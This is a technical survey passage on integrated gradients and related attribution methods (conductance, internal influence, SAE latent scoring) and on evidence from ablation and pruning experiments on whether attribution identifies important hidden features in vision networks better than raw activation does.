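Integrated gradients tied for seventh of 11 methods on ResNet-50 and for tenth of 13 on ViT-B/16, where it did barely better than choosing a pixel at random. On EfficientViT-B2 it tied for third, while Grad-CAM did worse than chance. Across the eight networks, the average correlation between two networks' rankings of the methods was only 0.35.

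Grad-CAM depends on a late layer's activity still matching where things are in the image. Nishankar and colleagues found that the activity in EfficientViT's last layer was spread much more evenly over the image than in Swin's, which probably explains the failure. Integrated gradients doesn't rely on a late layer's map, but its speckles hurt it in a test that uses only the highest-scoring pixel. Hesse and colleagues add up the scores in each patch, which averages out much of the speckle and may partly explain why they found fairly stable rankings across two convolutional networks and ViT-B/16.

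The pointing game also measures agreement with people rather than faithfulness, and it exaggerates success. Grad-CAM scored a perfect 1.00 on Swin-B, but only about half of its attribution lay within the object's exact outline. Nishankar and colleagues didn't report that stricter measure for integrated gradients.

Their faithfulness results are hard to use. One measure alters random sets of 224 pixels and correlates the attributions with the change in output. It couldn't distinguish any of the methods, perhaps because altering so few pixels changes the output too little. They also converted all scores to absolute values before testing, which discards the signs that mattered in the single-patch test. They don't state which baseline they used for integrated gradients.

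One result favours integrated gradients over a single gradient on transformers. Nishankar and colleagues measured how much each method's map changed when they slightly altered the image. On ResNet-50, the two methods were about equally unstable, at 0.91 for gradient times input and 0.89 for integrated gradients. On the transformer ViT-B/16, instability was 3.29 for gradient times input and 1.11 for integrated gradients.

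### What carries over to hidden features

Some weaknesses of integrated gradients may be smaller when it is applied to hidden features instead of pixels. Zero is a more natural baseline for a hidden feature than black is for a pixel, and there are fewer layers between a hidden feature and the output. Hesse and colleagues found that most methods scored worse on deeper ResNets, which suggests that attribution is easier through fewer layers, though they compared whole networks rather than layers of the same network.

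Grad-CAM weights activations using the gradients of hidden channels, so its good results on many networks are indirect evidence that these gradients contain useful information. But the tests behind those results score locations on the final map, so they don't measure whether Grad-CAM or integrated gradients would rank the channels correctly.

The multiplication that makes integrated gradients maps look like the photograph also applies to hidden features. With a zero baseline, a hidden feature's attribution is its activation times an average gradient. If activations vary much more than gradients, ranking features by absolute attribution will give nearly the same order as ranking them by raw activation, even in a network with random weights.

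Ranking pixels by their distance from the baseline, without using the network, would be the equivalent of ranking hidden features by raw activation. None of these benchmarks includes that control. The edge detectors come closest, but they measure contrast between neighbouring pixels. Pixel benchmarks therefore can't show whether attribution finds important hidden features better than activation does. Testing that requires ranking the same hidden features both ways and measuring the effects of removing them.

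## How does it score features inside the network?

The formula for integrated gradients doesn't require its inputs to be pixels. Researchers apply it inside networks in three ways:

- They credit an output to hidden features, for example to find which channels raised the "St Bernard" score.
- They credit one feature's activation to features in an earlier layer, for example to find which latents switched on a latent for drooping jowls.
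- They credit a feature's activation to pixels, to find which part of the photograph switched it on.

Only the first use measures how important a feature is to the label. The other two identify what caused the feature to activate. For example, grass in a photograph can activate a grass feature that has no effect on the label.

### Crediting an output to hidden features

Choose a layer, and let *h* be its activations on the image, *h*′ their baseline values, and *G* the rest of the network, which computes the output from *h*. The score of unit *j* is

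IGⱼ = (*h*ⱼ − *h*′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*G*(*h*′ + α(*h* − *h*′))/∂*h*ⱼ dα

This is the pixel formula with activations in place of pixel values, and the scores sum to *G*(*h*) − *G*(*h*′).

Suppose three units determine the output:

*G* = min(*h*₁, 2) + 3*h*₂ − 2*h*₃

The first term stops growing once *h*₁ reaches 2. For an image with activations 10, 1 and 2, the output is 2 + 3 − 4 = 1. With a baseline of zero, *h*₁ equals 10α along the line and reaches 2 at α = 0.2. The gradient with respect to *h*₁ is 1 before that point and 0 after it, so it averages 0.2, and multiplying by 10 gives a score of 2. The other two gradients are constant, so *h*₂ scores 3 and *h*₃ scores −4.

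| Method | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *h*₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 10 | 1 | 2 | 13 |
| Gradient times activation | 0 | 3 | −4 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 | 3 | −4 | 1 |
| Fall in output when the unit is set to zero | 2 | 3 | −4 | 1 |

Activation ranks *h*₁ far ahead of the others and does not show that *h*₃ lowers the output. Gradient times activation misses *h*₁ because of saturation. Integrated gradients matches the ablations exactly, but only because each unit has its own term in the sum. When units interact, as in *x*₁*x*₂², integrated gradients and ablation can give different scores.

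### Conductance and internal influence

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, start from the pixel attributions and divide them among the hidden units. By the chain rule, the gradient for a pixel is a sum over the units in a layer:

∂*F*/∂*x*ᵢ = Σⱼ (∂*F*/∂*h*ⱼ)(∂*h*ⱼ/∂*x*ᵢ)

Each term is the part of the pixel's effect that passes through one unit. If we put this sum into the pixel formula and keep the terms separate, we get the conductance of unit *j* for pixel *i*:

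Condᵢⱼ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂*F*/∂*h*ⱼ)(∂*h*ⱼ/∂*x*ᵢ) dα

The method computes gradients at each blend of the baseline image and the photograph. The results form a table with a row for each pixel and a column for each unit in a layer. Each row adds up to the pixel's integrated gradients attribution, and each column adds up to the unit's total conductance. The whole table adds up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′), so conductance satisfies completeness in every layer.

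A column is also a map of the image. Dhamdhere and colleagues found one channel in GoogLeNet whose map highlighted glare in photographs with different labels, and another whose map highlighted red regions.

Completeness holds only if the image's entire effect on the output passes through the chosen layer. In a vision transformer, each block adds its results to a running vector for each patch, so information can bypass the block. Scores for the running vectors after the block still add up to the change in output, but Melander and colleagues point out that scores for the neurons or attention outputs inside a single block don't.

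Internal influence, which Leino and colleagues introduced, leaves out the change in activation:

Infⱼ = ∫₀¹ ∂*F*/∂*h*ⱼ dα

Their general definition is the average gradient over any chosen set of images. For a single photograph, this is the gradient at that photograph. For all photographs of cats, it describes what the network responds to in cats. The formula above averages over the blends between a baseline and one photograph.

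Internal influence measures how strongly the output responds to a unit. If the three activations in the example rise in proportion to each other, their internal influences are 0.2, 3 and −2. Dhamdhere and colleagues object that such scores can have the wrong sign. For example, if a unit's activation goes from 0 to −1 and the output equals that activation, the unit has lowered the output by 1, but its internal influence is +1. A ReLU activation can't fall below a zero baseline, so with ReLUs, leaving out the change in activation is more likely to distort the sizes of the scores than their signs.

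### The path through the hidden layer

Dhamdhere and colleagues found that their way of computing conductance scaled badly, and they limited one of their tests to 100 images for this reason. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that the total conductance of a unit can be computed without going through the pixels:

1. The factor *x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ is the rate at which pixel *i* changes as α goes from 0 to 1, so we can write it as d*x*ᵢ/dα.
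2. Total conductance is a sum over pixels. The factor ∂*F*/∂*h*ⱼ is the same for every pixel, so it can move outside the sum.
3. The remaining sum is Σᵢ (∂*h*ⱼ/∂*x*ᵢ)(d*x*ᵢ/dα). By the chain rule, this is d*h*ⱼ/dα, the rate at which the unit's own activation changes.

Hence

Condⱼ = ∫₀¹ (∂*F*/∂*h*ⱼ)(d*h*ⱼ/dα) dα

The method applies integrated gradients along a path, treating the hidden activations as the inputs. In practice, one runs the network on each blended image, multiplies the unit's gradient by the change in its activation since the previous image, and adds up the products.

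Shrikumar and colleagues called this Neuron Integrated Gradients, but *RSI-Grad-CAM* (Lucas, Lerma and colleagues, 2022) uses the same name for attributing a neuron's activation to pixels.

The path in this result is the curve that the hidden activations trace as the image brightens, and it is rarely straight. In their 2016 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues tracked the activations of GoogLeNet's layers for 30 photographs. In the deepest layer, which has 50,176 neurons, the activation vector did nearly all of its turning while the image was still dim, and it pointed in almost exactly its final direction by the time α passed 0.6.

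Many later papers instead use a straight line between the baseline activations and the final ones, as in the first formula of this section. The choice of path doesn't affect the scores in the three-unit example, because a unit with its own term in the sum gets the same score on any path. It does affect them when units interact. Suppose the output is *h*₁*h*₂, and the activations at brightness α are *h*₁ = α and *h*₂ = α².

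| Method | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance, along the curve | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, along the straight line | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Total change times the gradient averaged along the curve | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/6 |

The method in the last row comes from research on language models. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced it for scoring connections, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives the version for single components. This version averages the gradient over blended inputs, then multiplies by the activation's total change, as if the activation had changed at a constant rate. The scores therefore don't generally sum to the change in output, although all three methods are called integrated gradients.

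A unit can also be active only in the dim images. Suppose *h*₁ rises steadily from 0 to 1, while *h*₂ rises from 0 to 1 by half brightness and then falls back to 0. The output *h*₁*h*₂ is 0 at both ends. Conductance gives *h*₁ a score of 0.5 and *h*₂ a score of −0.5, even though *h*₂ is inactive on the actual photograph. The straight line gives both units a score of 0.

Every point on the curve comes from running the network on an image, so the network can produce those activations together. The curve also connects each unit's score to the pixels. But the images are artificially dark, and the baseline has to be whatever activations the dark image produces. With the straight line, the user can choose a baseline for the layer itself, and the argument from rotating the axes supports this path where a layer has no special axes. The straight line seems easier to interpret when finding which of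 the features active on a photograph support its label, because it gives no credit to units that are active only in the dimmed copies.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for language models, compared blending the inputs with blending the activations. They used the scores to select circuits, which are small sets of connections that should suffice for a task. One measure scores circuits on how well they perform the task. Blending the inputs did better on this measure in nine of eleven combinations of model and task, with the largest gap, 3.20 to 2.07, for Gemma-2 on completing sentences with the right name. The other measure scores circuits on how closely they match the full model's behavior, including its mistakes. Blending the activations did slightly better on this one more often than not. The choice of path affects which components rank highly, and the better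 choice depends on the purpose.

### Scoring latents through the decoder

The latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) are not part of the original network, so we can't compute gradients for them until we connect them to it. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) connects them by treating the SAE's decomposition as a step in the network's computation. In this decomposition, the layer's activation vector *h* is the sum of each latent *a* times its dictionary vector *v*, plus a constant *b* and an error *ε*.

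Increasing the latent *a*ₖ by a small amount moves *h* in the direction *v*ₖ. The gradient for the latent is therefore the dot product of *v*ₖ with the gradient for *h*, which means multiplying matching entries and adding them up. With a baseline of zero, the score of the latent is

IGₖ = *a*ₖ × (*v*ₖ · *g*)

where *g* is the gradient for *h*, averaged along the path on which all the latents grow from zero. For example, if *v*ₖ = (0.6, 0.8) and *g* = (2, −1), each unit of the latent adds 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4 to the output. A latent with an activation of 5 then scores 2.

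The dictionary vectors *v* belong to the SAE's decoder, which rebuilds *h* from the latents. The score uses the decoder because the encoder, which computes the latents from *h*, determines when a latent is active but not how it affects later layers.

The error *ε* can either stay fixed along the path or grow from zero with the latents. If it stays fixed, the latents' scores sum to the output at *h* minus the output at *b* + *ε*, so whatever the SAE failed to capture remains in the baseline. If it grows, it gets its own score. Marks and colleagues include the errors as separate components. In their SAEs, the errors accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations. A large score for the error suggests that the latents leave out something the output depends on.

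Marks and colleagues use ten integration steps. Their baseline is zero for a single input and the second input's activations for a pair, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". An equivalent pair in vision would be a photograph and a copy with the dog edited out.

*Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) gives each concept several directions instead of one. The concept's integrated gradients score follows from the same chain rule and is the dot product of the parts of the activation vector and the averaged gradient that lie along those directions.

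In the last layer of CLIP, a shortcut called the Logit Lens skips the gradient and checks only how well a latent's dictionary vector aligns with the vector for a text label. Dreyer and colleagues show that this leaves out how active the latent is and the fact that CLIP compares only the directions of the image and text vectors, not their lengths. If a latent already points the same way as the image vector, increasing its activation lengthens the image vector without improving the match. The gradient includes a correction for this.

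### Crediting one feature to earlier features

To explain a feature's activation instead of a class score, we replace the output with that activation. Let *g*ᵢ be the function that computes feature *i* from the activations *h* of an earlier layer. The share of earlier feature *j* is

*A*ᵢⱼ = (*h*ⱼ − *h*′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*g*ᵢ(*h*′ + α(*h* − *h*′))/∂*h*ⱼ dα

The shares sum to the change in feature *i* between the baseline and the image. For latents from two SAEs, *g*ᵢ applies the earlier SAE's decoder, then the layers in between, then the later SAE's encoder.

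*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) uses this approach on a language model. It takes one latent's activation as the target and looks for earlier latents whose removal would lower that activation. To map which features interact, Bushnaq and colleagues compute such shares for all pairs of features in adjacent layers, including in a small network trained on CIFAR-10 images.

Bushnaq and colleagues also found a shortcut for ReLU layers. A ReLU's gradient depends only on whether its input is positive. If the input is a weighted sum with no constant term, scaling all the activations by α scales the sum too, so its sign never changes between the baseline of zero and the image. The gradient is the same along the whole line, so computing it once gives the exact integral. They use the same shortcut as an approximation for smoother functions that resemble a ReLU.

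Most layers do have constants. Bushnaq and colleagues treat each constant as the weight on an extra unit whose value is always 1, and increase that unit from zero along with the others when computing the scores. For example, ReLU(*h* − 1) is 0.1 when *h* = 1.1. If the constant stays fixed, *h* gets a score of 0.1. If the constant counts as a unit, *h* gets 1.1 and the constant gets −1. Both versions satisfy completeness, but *h*'s score is eleven times larger in the second.

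Dhamdhere and colleagues use a threshold like this one to argue that gradient times activation can overshoot. Their example sets *h* just below the threshold, where the gradient is zero, but the argument works if *h* is just above it. The overshoot disappears if we treat the constant as a feature with its own negative score.

An earlier feature can strongly affect a later one without affecting the label. Suppose the earlier feature raises the later one by 6, and each unit of the later feature adds 0.5 to the class score. The earlier feature's share of the later one is 6, but the connection adds only 3 points to the class score. If the later feature had no effect on the score, the share would still be 6, but the connection would add nothing. Edge attribution patching, a method from work on language models, estimates the connection's contribution to the score. It multiplies the change in the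 earlier feature by the gradient of the final output with respect to the later feature's input.

### Crediting a feature to pixels

The third use keeps the pixels as inputs and takes the activation of unit *j* as the output:

IGᵢ(*h*ⱼ) = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*h*ⱼ/∂*x*ᵢ dα

The pixel scores sum to the difference between the unit's activation on the photograph and its activation on the baseline image. These scores can help when a feature is active in one place because of something elsewhere in the image. For the CLIP latent for despair, an activation map would highlight the patch of floor, while pixel scores could highlight the spilled pills.

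These scores don't show whether the unit matters to the label, so it makes sense to select the units first. Leino and colleagues ranked the channels of VGG16, a convolutional network, by their influence on "sports car" and then used pixel scores to interpret the top two. One responded to the wheel and the other to the side of the car.

Conductance for individual pixels answers both questions because it includes the gradient of the output with respect to the unit. In the last hidden layer, this gradient is the weight that connects the unit to the label. *OPTIMUS-Prime* uses this to draw a single map for several selected units, multiplying each unit's pixel gradients by its weight before adding them. In earlier layers, the gradient changes along the path, so a unit's conductance map and its activation's pixel scores can look quite different.

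Melander and colleagues show that a unit's gradient times activation can also be divided exactly among pixels. Their method uses integrated gradients to divide the unit's activation among the pixels, then multiplies each pixel's score by the gradient of the output with respect to the unit at the actual image. The integral takes too much computation, so for their own pictures they multiply each pixel's value by two gradients at the image: the output's gradient with respect to the unit and the unit's gradient with respect to the pixel.

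### Pooling over positions and images

A channel has one neuron for each position, so ranking channels requires combining many scores. Dhamdhere and colleagues add up the conductances of all the neurons in a channel. Melander and colleagues do the same for ResNet-50, and in a vision transformer they add up each hidden dimension's scores over the patches. Adding signed scores preserves completeness, but a score of +5 at one position and −5 at another cancel out.

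This cancellation is common in early layers. When Melander and colleagues summed the positive and negative scores separately, they found that channels in the early layers of ResNet-50 with large positive totals also tended to have large negative ones. The relationship weakened in deeper layers. They suggest that early features such as edges and textures are strongly correlated across the image, and that channels contribute with both signs to remove the correlation. An early-layer channel with a small signed total may still have a large effect.

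Combining scores over many images raises the same problem. Consider three features and 100 images:

| Feature's scores | Average | Average size | Root mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 on half of the images, −3 on the other half | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 on one image, 0 on the rest | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.5 on every image | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Bushnaq and colleagues use the root mean square to avoid cancellation. It also gives extra weight to rare, large scores, which is why the second feature overtakes the third. This helps find features that matter a lot on a few images, but it makes the ranking sensitive to outliers. For transformers, the researchers add up the signed scores over positions in the earlier layer before squaring, so scores from different positions can still cancel.

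Marks and colleagues use signed averages over examples. When sentences follow a template, they average each position separately, because each position plays the same role in every sentence. Otherwise they sum over positions before averaging over examples. Photographs are usually like sentences without a template, since a dog can be anywhere in the frame.

*Beyond Patching* (2026) describes another kind of pooling, which scores a unit by adding up the absolute scores of all its connections. This keeps positive and negative scores from cancelling out, but loses the direction of the effect.

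Whether to use signed or absolute scores depends on the purpose. Mueller and colleagues rank by signed score when they want a circuit that performs a task well, and by absolute score when they want one that behaves like the whole model. A signed average over photographs of St Bernards works for finding features that support that label, but the average absolute score or root mean square is better for finding features that the network uses in any way.

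### How much computation it takes

For a single feature and a single output, ablation is cheaper than integrated gradients and measures the effect directly. Integrated gradients has the advantage when there are many features. With *d* features in each layer and *m* integration steps, the approximate numbers of passes are:

| What to score | Ablation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| One feature's effect on one output | 1 | *m* |
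| All *d* features' effects on one output | *d* | *m* |
| All pairs of features between two layers | *d*² | *d* × *m* |

In the last row, integrated gradients needs a backward pass for each later feature at each step. With 1,000 features per layer and ten steps, that is 10,000 backward passes, compared with a million ablations.

The figure of *d*² assumes that we ablate each connection separately, which is necessary to measure its effect on the final output. To measure only how the later features change, we can ablate each earlier feature once and record all the later ones, which takes *d* forward passes. Integrated gradients takes more passes than this, and the two methods can give different scores. *Beyond Patching* notes that edge attribution patching can roughly estimate every connection's effect on one final output in a small, fixed number of passes.

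The path also affects the amount of computation. A straight line in activation space requires a separate set of runs for each layer, because changing the activations in one layer changes those in all later ones. Twelve layers with ten steps each take about 120 gradient computations. Conductance takes ten, because one backward pass from each blended image gives the gradients for every layer.

Running times depend heavily on the implementation. Melander and colleagues scored 16 layers of ResNet-50 on 50,000 ImageNet images. Integrated gradients with ten steps took 4.1 hours and a version of gradient times activation took 1.3 hours, so ten steps took only about three times as long as one gradient. On a language model with 5.4 billion parameters, the same two methods took about 8 seconds and 0.7 seconds per input. In an experiment by Shrikumar and colleagues on handwritten digits, integrated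 gradients took 564 seconds with ten steps and 1,083 seconds with 100, while a single-gradient method took 14 seconds. They processed only one image's blends at a time and expected better batching to make integrated gradients faster.

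## Does it find important features better than raw activation in convolutional networks?

Researchers have ranked the channels of several convolutional networks by attribution and by raw activation, then compared the effects of removing the top channels in each ranking. Attribution has nearly always done better, but most of the tests are small, and several put activation at an unnecessary disadvantage.

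### Why activation can mislead

After a ReLU, a channel's activation is never negative, but the channel can still lower a class score. Suppose a channel for black fur has an activation of 6, and each unit of activation lowers the "St Bernard" score by 0.5. A channel for red and white coats has an activation of 2, and each unit raises the score by 2. Ranking by activation puts black fur first, even though removing that channel would raise the score by 3 rather than lower it.

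Opposing effects are common. Dhamdhere and colleagues switched off the filters (channels) of a convolutional network that judges the sentiment of reviews, one at a time. For each of 100 inputs, they compared the sum of the signed effects with the sum of their sizes. The two sums would be equal if all the filters pushed the score the same way, but the signed sum was far smaller for most inputs.

An active feature can also have no effect on later layers. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) describes a case where two features are strongly active but the neuron they feed into stays at zero. For example, let the neuron be ReLU(*h*₁ − *h*₂), with *h*₁ = 8 and *h*₂ = 9. It outputs 0, so integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives both features an attribution of zero, as does LRP, the method the paper extends.

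Zero is the right score for *h*₁, because removing it changes nothing. But *h*₂ matters because it keeps the neuron off, and removing it would raise the neuron from 0 to 8. Activation happens to rank *h*₂ first here, while attribution misses it.

Activation carries some information about importance. The same paper reports a correlation of 0.547 between activation and relevance for one strongly active neuron. *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016) scores channels by gradient times activation to remove the least important ones. In a VGG network for recognising birds, activation tracked this score especially closely among the 10% of channels with the lowest scores. This makes sense because a channel that is rarely active can't contribute much, whatever its gradient.

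### What activations and outputs leave open

Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that activations and outputs recorded on many images do not in general determine the effect of an intervention. This limits one way of trying to improve on raw activation without gradients, which is to look for features that rise and fall with the output.

Suppose two channels always have the same activation on natural photographs, and the output always equals that activation. The network could be computing *h*₁, *h*₂ or 3*h*₁ − 2*h*₂, since all three give the same output on every photograph. If *h*₂ is set to zero when both channels are at 5, the output stays the same under the first formula, falls by 5 under the second and rises by 10 under the third. No statistic of the activations and outputs on the photographs can distinguish the three formulas,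 but the gradient with respect to *h*₂ can, because it is 0, 1 and −2 respectively.

The general result concerns the set *V* of directions that we can build from differences between observed activation vectors. If an intervention moves the activations, on average, in a direction outside *V*, its first-order effect could be any number, positive or negative. The proof adds a linear term to the network's function that is zero on all the observed data but not along the new direction. The proof therefore assumes that we can't rule out functions altered in this way.

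The theorem doesn't show how often activation misleads in a trained network. It matters most when there are few observations and many features. Guo and colleagues estimated effects within groups of at most eleven prompts, so *V* had at most ten dimensions, and nearly all of a typical intervention lay outside it. With 50,000 photographs and 2,048 channels, the observed differences could well cover every direction, in which case the theorem would not apply. Even then, estimating effects from correlations would be hard if the channels were strongly correlated with each other.

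Guo and colleagues also measured the practical difference on four language models: GPT-2, two sizes of Gemma 2, and Llama 3.1. They removed sparse autoencoder latents one at a time and tested how well the gradient and a linear probe (a regression of the output on the latent's activation) predicted whether the output would rise or fall. Among the removals that had any effect, the gradient gave the correct direction in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model, and the probe in 17–35%.

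The probes did worse than chance partly because each one measures a latent only at the last position of the prompt. If the latent is active only earlier, the probe predicts no change, which Guo and colleagues count as a wrong sign. Summing a convolutional channel's activations over the whole image would avoid this problem, so there is no reason to expect the same percentages in vision. The gradients were also ordinary ones, not integrated along a path.

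Gradient attribution and correlation also selected different latents. Sets of up to ten latents chosen by gradient attribution had larger effects on new prompts than those chosen by correlation, in every combination of model and task.

### Ablating filters in GoogLeNet

Dhamdhere and colleagues made the most direct comparison in vision. They worked with 5,484 filters from nine layers of GoogLeNet and 100 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph and each scoring method, they:

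1. scored the filters and took the ten with the highest scores;
2. switched off each of the ten in turn, by setting its bias to minus infinity so that its ReLU always outputs zero;
3. recorded how far the logit of the predicted label fell;
4. calculated the correlation between the scores and these falls.

"How Important Is a Neuron?" compares conductance, which extends integrated gradients to hidden units, with activation, gradient times activation, and internal influence, which leaves out the change in the unit's activation. It also makes a similar comparison on a sentiment network.

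| Method | GoogLeNet | Sentiment network |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Internal influence | 0.487 | −0.43 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |

Gradient times activation has the highest correlation on both networks, but Dhamdhere and colleagues discount this result. They argue that removing one filter while leaving the others in place is much like taking a gradient, so the test artificially favours a method based on one gradient at the actual image. This objection is reasonable if we want to know how filters work together, but gradient times activation is still the better predictor here of what happens when we remove one filter.

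Integrated gradients and a single gradient both do much better than activation, so the experiment supports attribution over activation, but it doesn't show that integrated gradients are better than a single gradient. Shrikumar and colleagues found almost no difference between the two on a small network for handwritten digits. They reset the 10% of neurons whose activations differed most from the baseline, and compared the change in output with the sum of those neurons' scores. In the first convolutional layer, the average error was 457.9 for conductance and 457.3 for the gradient multiplied by the change in activation.

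The correlation of 0.07 for activation covers only the ten most active filters. It shows that activation is almost useless for ranking those ten by importance, but it doesn't show that they matter less than other filters.

The ten filters could also come from any of the nine layers. Conductances have the same scale in every layer because they add up to the same total. Activations have no such common scale, and early layers have more positions to add up. Ranking filters within one layer would have been a fairer test of activation.

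Dhamdhere and colleagues then removed several filters together. When they followed the conductance ranking, they had to remove an average of 3.7 of the 5,484 filters to change the predicted label. Only 3 of the 100 photographs required removing more than ten, and none required more than 16. Removing the ten filters with the highest internal influence instead changed the prediction for only 5 photographs. That so few removals were enough under the conductance ranking shows that conductance finds filters the prediction depends on. But they give no equivalent figure for the most active filters or for random ones, so we can't tell from this result how much conductance improves on activation.

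### Choosing filters for a small classifier

A second experiment tested whether each method could find filters that matter for a whole class. Dhamdhere and colleagues set up four tasks, each with five ImageNet labels. One task was to tell apart five dog breeds, another was to do the same for five kinds of water vessel, and the other two used labels chosen at random. Each label had about 30 training images and 20 test images.

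For each method, they combined a filter's scores over the training images of each label and selected the filters with the highest value for any label. They then trained a simple linear classifier that could use only those filters. Guessing would give an accuracy of 20%. These are the percentages over all four tasks:

| Method | 5 filters | 10 filters | 15 filters | 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
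| Activation | 46.52 | 48.51 | 55.81 | 60.45 |
| Internal influence | 48.50 | 62.23 | 71.37 | 72.50 |
| Gradient times activation | 56.94 | 76.01 | 79.74 | 84.39 |
| Conductance | 68.85 | 81.58 | 85.99 | 87.79 |

Five filters chosen by conductance did better than twenty chosen by activation. The gap was widest for labels whose images look nothing alike. In the task with matchsticks, meerkats, ruffed grouse, cheeseburgers and toasters, five filters scored 88.10% when chosen by conductance and 54.76% when chosen by activation. For water vessels, the figures were 48.78% and 37.80%.

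The test sets were small. The percentages for water vessels are consistent with a set of 82 images, so with five filters conductance beat activation by nine images and beat internal influence by three. The overall advantage over activation is too large and consistent to be explained by sampling error, but the smaller differences between the attribution methods could be.

A more serious problem with the test is that conductance scores filters for a particular label, while a filter's average activation doesn't depend on the label's score. A filter for fur may be strongly active on every breed of dog and so rank at the top for all five, even though it is useless for telling them apart. Ranking filters by their average activation on one label minus their average on the others could correct for this without gradients. Dhamdhere and colleagues didn't include this control, so we can't tell how much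 of the gap comes from attribution and how much from taking the label into account.

The experiment also measures how informative the filters are to a new classifier. GoogLeNet might make little use of an informative filter, or rely on one that doesn't help a linear classifier. The ablation results are better evidence of what GoogLeNet uses.

### Keeping only the top units of VGG16

Leino and colleagues kept a small part of VGG16's first fully connected layer, which has 4,096 units. They set the rest of the layer to zero and checked whether the network could still recognise a given class. They call the reduced network an expert for that class.

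They ranked units by the gradient of the class score, averaged over images of the class. This isn't integrated gradients, because it has no baseline and doesn't multiply by the activation. They kept some units with the most positive influence and some with the most negative, tried different numbers of each, and chose the combination with the best recall, which is the share of the class's images that the network recognises. For comparison, they built experts from the units with the highest average activation on the class. The table shows the recall for five randomly selected classes:

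| Class | Original network | Influence expert | Activation expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Bonnet | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Park bench | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Sloth bear | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Pelican | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

The reduced networks can outperform the original because they lose units that support other labels. Average recall was 0.46 for the original network, 0.57 for the activation experts and 0.81 for the influence experts.

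The difference was even larger when Leino and colleagues kept very few units. Influence experts could match the original network with as little as 1% of the layer's units, while activation experts needed at least half. With about 1%, activation experts recognised no images in any case tried. Ranking units by their influence over the whole class worked nearly as well as ranking them separately for each image, so the selected units seem to matter for the class in general.

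Precision was 1.0 for every network, so none of them assigned an image from another class to the target class. That is surprising with 1,000 labels, and may mean that the test included few images from similar classes. If so, an expert would lose little for over-predicting its own class. This would help the influence experts most, since their units are the ones that raise the class score.

As in the GoogLeNet test, the activation ranking uses each unit's average activation on the class without subtracting its average on other classes, so units that are active on everything take up places in the expert. This may well be why the small activation experts failed completely.

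Still, Leino and colleagues' results are hard to explain if gradients add nothing. They are also better than internal influence's performance on GoogLeNet would suggest, where it barely beat activation with five filters (48.50% against 46.52%). Methods that combine the gradient with the activation did better there than either factor alone.

### Evidence from pruning

Pruning shrinks a network by removing its least important parts, so it also requires a way to score importance. Two works connect pruning with integrated gradients, but neither compares integrated gradients with raw activation.

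Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, looked for the neurons in VGG-16 that are critical to its response to a single image. Earlier work had found them by pruning, searching for a small set of neurons that gives the same output as the whole network. Khakzar and colleagues object that this set may have little to do with how the network originally processed the image, because removing some neurons changes the inputs to others, and a neuron that was inactive on the image can become active and take their place.

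One test on 1,000 ImageNet images used each method to select the top 10% of neurons, then measured how many of those had been inactive in the original network. With a greedy pruning algorithm, about 69% had been inactive. That algorithm was designed to fail, since it never removes inactive neurons, but even the version of an existing pruning method that did better on this measure selected about 8% inactive neurons. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline and 50 steps selects none, because an inactive neuron always scores zero.

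Raw activation would pass this test equally well, since it also gives inactive neurons a score of zero. The experiment is a good argument against reading a pruned network as an explanation, but it can't show whether attribution finds important features better than activation does.

Khakzar and colleagues came closer to testing this in another experiment, where they generated images that maximise the network's response when it can use only certain neurons. When they used all the neurons that were active on a photograph of figs, the generated image resembled the whole photograph. When they used the top 2% by integrated gradients, it contained only the figs, and the top 2% by gradient times activation gave a similar image. This suggests that attribution picks out the active neurons relevant to the label, but it is one visual example, and the control uses all active neurons instead of the most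 active 2%.

*SInGE* (Yvinec, Dapogny and colleagues, 2022) uses a form of integrated gradients to decide which neurons to prune. It integrates over a neuron's weights, not its activation. The method shrinks the weights towards zero in small steps, multiplies their size by the size of the gradient at each step, and adds up the results. It prunes the neuron with the smallest total first. Since all the terms are positive, the scores don't satisfy completeness.

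They compared this with simpler criteria on ResNet-56, a convolutional network with an accuracy of 93.46% on CIFAR-10. The table shows its accuracy after they removed 75%, 85% or 90% of the parameters:

| Criterion | 75% removed | 85% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the weights | 42.35 | 19.13 | 10.00 |
| Gradient | 77.68 | 28.31 | 10.00 |
| Size times gradient | 92.36 | 90.28 | 10.00 |
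| Gradients summed along the path | 93.01 | 91.90 | 77.20 |
| Size times gradient, summed along the path | 93.23 | 92.80 | 85.38 |

Size here means the size of the weights, so the first row doesn't test activation. The pattern is still similar to the one in GoogLeNet, with the product of size and gradient doing far better than either alone. Integrating the gradient along a path made little difference until Yvinec and colleagues had removed most of the network. They also found that some neurons' gradients grew sharply as their weights shrank, which a single gradient measured at the start would not show.

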